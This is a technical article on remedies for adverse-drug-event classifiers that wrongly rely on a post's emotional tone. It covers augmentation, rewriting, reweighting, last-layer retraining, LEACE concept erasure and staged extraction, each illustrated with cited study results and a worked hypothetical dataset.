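A developer who finds a tone gap can change the training examples, the text the classifier receives, the training procedure, the model's internal representation of a post, or the question the classifier answers. Evidence for these remedies comes mostly from related problems, such as denied side effects, misinformation and medical images, so a developer should retest any of them on tone.

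### Adding the missing examples

The most direct remedy is *data augmentation*, which means adding training examples of a kind the data lack. For tone, these are favourable reports of harm and angry posts that report none. Both kinds are needed, even though the favourable reports are the ones the classifier misses.

The invented collection of 10,000 posts shows why this is a mistake. It has 900 ADE reports, of which 720 are negative and 180 are not, and 9,100 posts without an ADE, of which 2,275 are negative and 6,825 are not. The table shows how likely the classifier would consider an ADE in two posts from earlier: the angry complaint about a lost Zoloft refill, which contains "sick" and "headache", and the cheerful report from the patient who couldn't be woken.

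| Training data | Share of ADEs | Refill complaint | Cheerful report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 9% | 56% | 28% |
| With 1,980 more favourable reports | 24% | 56% | 83% |
| With 540 more favourable reports and 4,550 more angry posts without harm | 9.5% | 30% | 61% |

Both additions make tone uninformative, because the same share of posts under each label is then negative. But adding only favourable reports also makes ADEs much more common in training, so the classifier becomes more likely to flag any post. It still flags the refill complaint, and it would now also flag a cheerful post containing the same two words. With both kinds added, the classifier labels both posts correctly at a 50% threshold.

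Adding both also helps because examples that come from templates or a language model tend to share a style. If they all have the label "ADE", the classifier can learn to recognise the style instead of the harm.

Angry posts that report no harm are easy to find, so a developer can collect real ones. Reports of harm with a favourable tone are scarcer, at least on Twitter, so the developer will often have to take them from drug reviews or create them by rewriting existing posts.

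### What worked for denied side effects

Researchers have tried augmentation on a similar problem, in which programs extract a side effect from a post whose writer denies having it. For *NADE* (Scaboro, Portelli and colleagues, 2021), four volunteers rewrote tweets reporting a side effect as denials. For example, "fluoxetine, got me going crazy" became "fluoxetine, didn't get me going crazy". The volunteers checked one another's work and discarded 7 of the 260 tweets. The researchers added the other 253 to a training set of 1,627 tweets and tested the programs only on real tweets, including 73 denials.

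They also tried a separate negation detector, which discards any extracted side effect that falls within a negated phrase. The table shows BERT's results. False extractions are the number of side effects BERT wrongly extracted from the 73 tweets, averaged over five runs.

| Remedy | False extractions | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.4 | 50.2 | 65.6 | 56.8 |
| Added tweets | 23.2 | 58.9 | 63.9 | 61.2 |
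| Negation detector (NegEx) | 24.4 | 55.6 | 58.0 | 56.7 |
| Both | 13.6 | 58.7 | 58.0 | 58.3 |

The two remedies removed about the same number of false extractions, but the detector reduced recall far more. It discarded real side effects that patients had described with a negation, as in "After taking this drug I cannot sleep anymore".

The kind of example mattered more than the amount of data. Adding 100 ordinary tweets without an ADE changed nothing. Adding 100 rewritten tweets helped BERT only a little, reducing false extractions to 69.0, but adding 150 reduced them to 42.4. A developer who sees no improvement after adding a few dozen favourable reports may therefore need to add more.

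In *Increasing adverse drug events extraction robustness on social media*, Scaboro, Portelli and colleagues (2022) extended the work to speculation, as in "really possible #restlesslegs with #quetiapine?" The extended dataset is called SNAX. They report that added examples cut false extractions by about 60% for both negation and speculation, while separate detectors cut them by about 50% for negation and up to 80% for speculation. With both kinds of example added, false extractions from denials fell by only a third for SpanBERT, one of the four models. Recall fell by 4 to 11 points with both kinds of example, and by about 20 points when the researchers also used the detectors.

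Adding examples is the more promising of the two methods for tone. A detector that discards some of the classifier's answers can remove false alarms, but it cannot recover a cheerful report of harm that the classifier missed.

Augmentation can also create a new shortcut. MacPhail and colleagues' models often missed ADEs in sentences with an unrelated negation. The models may have learned that a negation means "no ADE" from tweets in the collection that people had rewritten to deny a side effect. Similarly, a classifier trained on too many favourable reports with the same cheerful phrase could learn to treat that phrase as a sign of harm.

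A language model can write the extra examples. In *Mitigating Biases in Hate Speech Detection from A Causal Perspective*, Zhang, Chen and Yang (2023) had GPT-3 write harmless sentences about groups that hateful posts often mention. This is much like writing angry posts that report no harm. Training with these sentences gave an average F1 of 86.4 across nine datasets, compared with 85.3 for removing the misleading words and 84.0 for training with neither change. The gains are small, but ordinary test sets show little of the benefit of removing a shortcut.

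Zhang and colleagues kept only the sentences for which a majority of several classifiers agreed with the intended label. This would be risky for reports that describe harm in a favourable tone, because if the classifiers all relied on tone, they would reject the examples needed for training. People should check the labels instead.

### Rewriting posts before classification

Instead of adding examples, a developer can try to remove tone from every post. Wan and colleagues had a language model rewrite texts in three ways before both training and testing. The first was a plain paraphrase. The second kept the content but made the text emotionally neutral, and the third summarised the facts and left out sentiment. The researchers compared the three in the experiment where tone always pointed to the wrong answer at test time. The table shows average accuracy over 16 datasets, in per cent.

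| Detector | No rewriting | Paraphrase | Neutral | Summary | Original texts, ordinary split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 9.1 | 14.7 | 34.9 | 40.0 | 78.1 |
| DeBERTa | 19.2 | 22.7 | 44.0 | 45.4 | 80.2 |
| CATCH | 17.0 | 23.9 | 47.6 | 51.0 | 78.2 |

Summaries helped most, but BERT's 40.0% is still below the 50% it would get by guessing, so the summaries must have kept some of the tone. In one of Wan and colleagues' examples, the summarizing model wrote that young men cleaning up after a riot were "involved in restoring order" when the text was cheerful, and "forced to clean up" when it was gloomy. Neither summary contains an openly emotional word, but a classifier could still learn the difference.

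Rewriting twice worked better than rewriting once. On the vaccine claims, DeBERTa's accuracy was 44.8% with neutral texts, 58.0% with summaries, and 69.2% with texts made neutral and then summarised. Rewriting slightly reduced accuracy where there was no real shortcut to remove. In the experiment on young and old writers, BERT's accuracy fell from 73.4% to about 72% with each method.

For reports of side effects, the greater danger is that rewriting deletes the mention of harm. A model that leaves out sentiment may also leave out "a bit queasy". It might drop "thank u" from the fluoxetine tweet, although those words connect the nap to the drug, or remove a patient's explanation that they wanted to lose weight. The instructions should therefore require the model to keep every drug and symptom, any link between them, and whether the writer welcomed the effect. People should then compare a sample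 of the rewrites with the originals.

Even if rewriting rarely deletes the mention of harm, it can lose more reports than it gains. Suppose that a classifier finds 90% of the 720 negative ADE reports in the invented collection and 75% of the 180 others. Raising the second rate to 90% would add 27 reports. But if rewriting deleted the mention of harm from 5% of all ADE reports, the classifier would miss about 39 that it would otherwise have found.

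Rewriting also requires running a language model on every post, both in training and in use. This was reasonable for Wan and colleagues, because the prompted models they tested were poor at judging misinformation directly. Prompted models are much better at detecting side effects, so a developer who is already paying for one might do better to have it classify the posts instead of rewriting them.

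Deleting emotional words takes less work, but choosing the words is difficult. In *Revealing the Limitations of Exploiting Causal Effects to Resolve Linguistic Spurious Correlations*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) examined a common method that estimates how much each word's presence changes the label. In book reviews, positive words had an average effect of 0.547 when the rest of the sentence had equal numbers of positive and negative words. When it had three more positive words than negative ones, the effect was only 0.239, since the sentence would have been positive anyway. A developer who tests tone words one at a time may therefore underestimate their influence in posts that are cheerful throughout. Words such as "pain" are also unsafe to delete, because they may describe the harm being reported.

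### Giving rare examples more weight

Someone with a modest number of favourable reports can make each one count for more. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all posts, and the 180 ADE reports that don't sound negative are only 1.8% of the invented collection. To give the four combinations of harm and tone equal influence, a developer can multiply each post's error by

10,000 / (4 × number of posts with the same combination).

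The weight is 13.9 for those 180 reports and 0.37 for the 6,825 posts with neither harm nor negative tone. One favourable report therefore counts as much as about 38 of the harmless posts, and so does any post mislabelled as a favourable report. Such mistakes are likely because annotators have to judge whether a pleased patient welcomed the effect. These weights also give ADEs half the total weight, so the developer needs to reset the flagging threshold using posts with a realistic share of ADEs.

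*Group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO), the method that Sagawa and colleagues tested on bird photographs, concentrates on whichever group the classifier currently handles worst. It chooses the classifier's internal weights θ to

minimise max over *g* of *L*ᵍ(θ),

where *L*ᵍ is the average error on group *g*. If the classifier does badly on favourable reports, training focuses on them until another group becomes the worst. This requires a tone label as well as an ADE label for every training post. A sentiment program could supply the tone labels, but it would tend to mark any post about pain as negative and so overlook some favourable reports.

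*Last-layer retraining* needs fewer labels. The developer trains the classifier as usual, then replaces its final layer, the part that turns the model's internal description of a post into an answer. The developer trains the new layer on a separate set of posts while keeping the rest of the model fixed. In the version called deep feature reweighting, this set contains equal numbers of posts for each combination of harm and tone, and only these posts need tone labels. The method depends on the earlier layers having already learned to recognise harm, with the original final layer giving tone too much weight.

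Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated why retraining the last layer on a separate set of data helps. Earlier work had found improvements even when the separate set was as unbalanced as the training data, which suggested that retraining itself had some benefit. They tested this on two image datasets and two text datasets, where they used BERT to detect toxic comments and to judge pairs of sentences. They found no improvement when the separate set had the same balance as the training data, but large improvements in the worst group's accuracy when it was better balanced. So the method still needs favourable reports, although it may need fewer of them.

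They also examined *automatic feature reweighting*, a variant that needs no tone labels. It retrains the final layer with a weight for each post proportional to

exp(−γ*p*) / *n*,

where *p* is the probability that the first classifier gave to the right label, *n* is the number of posts with that label, and the developer chooses γ. In the earlier example, the classifier gave a racing heart a 79% chance of being an ADE in a negative post and 24% in a cheerful one. With γ = 4, the cheerful report would get nine times the weight of the negative one. Hill and colleagues attribute the success of this variant mainly to its balancing the groups indirectly. But it gives extra weight to anything the classifier got wrong, including vague posts and posts with the wrong label.

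None of these methods can make up for having very few examples. If one tweet in 1,000 is a favourable report, MacPhail and colleagues' 28,468 tweets contain about 28, and a large model could memorise them.

### Erasing tone from the model's vectors

A language model represents each post as a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. *Concept erasure* removes the information about one concept, such as tone, from these vectors. The best-known method is LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which replaces each vector *x* with

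*x*′ = *x* − Σ^(1/2) *P* Σ^(−1/2) (*x* − μ),

where μ is the average vector and Σ describes how the numbers vary together. The formula first rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction. *P* then picks out the direction that separates the average negative post from the average of the others. LEACE subtracts each post's position along that direction and undoes the rescaling. The two averages are then identical, so no linear classifier, which adds up the numbers with fixed weights, can use the vectors to predict tone any better than a constant guess. This guarantee holds only for the posts used to calculate the formula.

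This also removes some information about harm. In the invented collection, 24% of negative posts report an ADE, against 2.6% of the rest. A perfect classifier that scored ADE posts 1 and all others 0 would average 0.24 on negative posts and 0.026 on the rest. After LEACE, every linear score must have the same average on both groups, so no linear classifier can score every post perfectly.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this conflict and measures it on 19,237 chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept to erase was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition. LEACE lowered the probability that a linear classifier scores a random X-ray with a collapsed lung above a random X-ray without one, from 0.907 to 0.731. Collapsed lungs with a tube became harder to detect than those without, so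 the correction had gone too far. The same error with tone would make a classifier miss patients who complain.

To solve this, He and colleagues removed the difference separately among X-rays with a collapsed lung and among those without, which reduced the score only to 0.865. For side effects, this would mean making cheerful and gloomy ADE reports alike on average, and doing the same for posts without an ADE. The developer needs both the tone and ADE labels to calculate the formula, but not to apply it to new posts. The method is again weakest for the rarest combination, because a few dozen cheerful ADE reports give a poor estimate of a direction in 768 dimensions.

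How much plain LEACE lowers a classifier's performance also depends on how closely the concept and the label are linked. He and colleagues measure the link as the difference between two shares, which is 0.77 for the X-rays and would be 0.21 for the invented posts (24% minus 2.6%). In their tests on pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, a linear classifier's performance fell by only a few hundredths when the link was about as strong as in the posts, so the loss from removing tone may be modest.

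In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) found the same pattern in text. They erased gender from BERT's vectors for short biographies and then classified the person's profession. The more closely profession and gender were linked in the data, the more LEACE lowered both average accuracy and accuracy in the worst group. Their own method, which preserves the link between the vectors and the task label, did better. But they proved that the two methods give identical predictions if the developer then retrains the final layer without *regularisation*, a penalty that keeps the layer's weights small.

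Geometry explains part of the loss. In a simple case described in *Hidden not Deleted* (2026), the directions for two features have a cosine of ρ, and removing one leaves 1 − ρ² of the other's squared length. If the cosine between tone and harm were 0.5, removing tone would leave 75% of the harm direction's squared length. At 0.8, it would leave only 36%. According to the paper, this is not a failure of LEACE, which was never guaranteed to preserve a second task.

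LEACE also leaves behind information about tone that a nonlinear classifier can extract. In one experiment in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), accuracy at predicting the erased concept fell only from 88.0% to 84.5%. A small neural network trained on the vectors LEACE produces may therefore learn to use tone again.

Erasing sentiment from a classifier's internal representations may be more useful for diagnosing its dependence on tone than for reducing it. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that erasing sentiment from each of BERT's 12 layers in turn had a larger effect than erasing a random direction, particularly in the later layers. To test an ADE classifier, one could erase tone without retraining and run the matched pairs again. If the tone gap shrinks much more than it does after random erasure, the classifier was using the sentiment direction. Looking only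 at overall recall would be misleading, since recall could also fall if erasure removed information about harm.

### Extracting the facts before deciding

A classifier that gives one answer for a whole post can mix every clue together. A program can instead work in stages. It first copies out the drug and the effect, then records whether the writer connects them and whether the writer welcomed the effect. A fixed rule then flags the post if the writer connects the effect to the drug and doesn't clearly welcome it. For the fluoxetine tweet, the program would record "fluoxetine" and "14 hour nap", that the writer connects them, and that it is unclear whether the writer welcomed the nap. The rule would then send the tweet to a reviewer. The cheerful wording can't influence the rule directly because the rule never receives it.

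Tone can still affect the earlier stages. Korkontzelos and colleagues' program, which extracted side effects word by word, missed some in posts with positive wording. But a developer can run the matched pairs through each stage separately to find where the gap arises, which is impossible when a classifier gives only a single answer.

The closest evidence comes from Scaboro and colleagues' negation detectors, which also check what another program has extracted. Their loss of recall illustrates the main drawback of using several stages, since each one can lose real reports. If three stages each keep 90% of the real reports and their errors are unrelated, only 73% get through. It therefore makes sense to discard a post only when a stage gives a clear reason, and to have people review doubtful cases. Li and Lin's fine-tuned model had higher recall on vague tweets when it wrote out its reasoning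 first, though they did not test whether this reduced the influence of tone.

### Judging whether a remedy was worth it

Tone helps a classifier on average wherever negative posts report harm more often, so reducing its dependence on tone may lower its score on an ordinary test set. For example, a remedy might raise recall from 75% to 85% on the 180 ADE reports that aren't negative, but lower it from 90% to 87% on the 720 that are. The tone gap would shrink from 15 points to 2. But the classifier would find 18 more of the non-negative reports and about 22 fewer of the negative ones, so overall recall would fall from 87.0% to 86.6%.

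The remedy slightly lowers the overall figure on the old test set, but for the well-liked new drug from earlier, where only 30% of the ADE reports are negative, it would raise recall from 79.5% to 85.6%. The choice therefore depends on which drugs the system will monitor. If they include new ones, the small loss seems acceptable.

Scaboro and colleagues argue that some loss of recall matters little in social media monitoring, because a program that misses "no sleep" in one post will probably find "sleepless night" in another. This is persuasive if the misses are random. But misses caused by tone are concentrated among the drugs that patients like, so collecting more posts will not correct the comparison between drugs.

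After applying a remedy, the developer needs to test the classifier on templates not used in training. If the developer divides the cases at random, the same template would appear in both the training and test sets with different drugs, and the classifier could pass by recognising the sentence. Each template and each cheerful phrase should therefore appear in only one set. The phrases need separating too because a model that has learned to ignore "I'm so happy with it" may still react to "best decision ever". Scaboro and colleagues set a stricter standard by training on rewritten tweets and testing only on real ones.

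The new test should also cover abilities that the remedy could have damaged, particularly recognising welcome effects. A developer who compares several remedies on one test set should keep a second set for retesting the best one, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually an overestimate.
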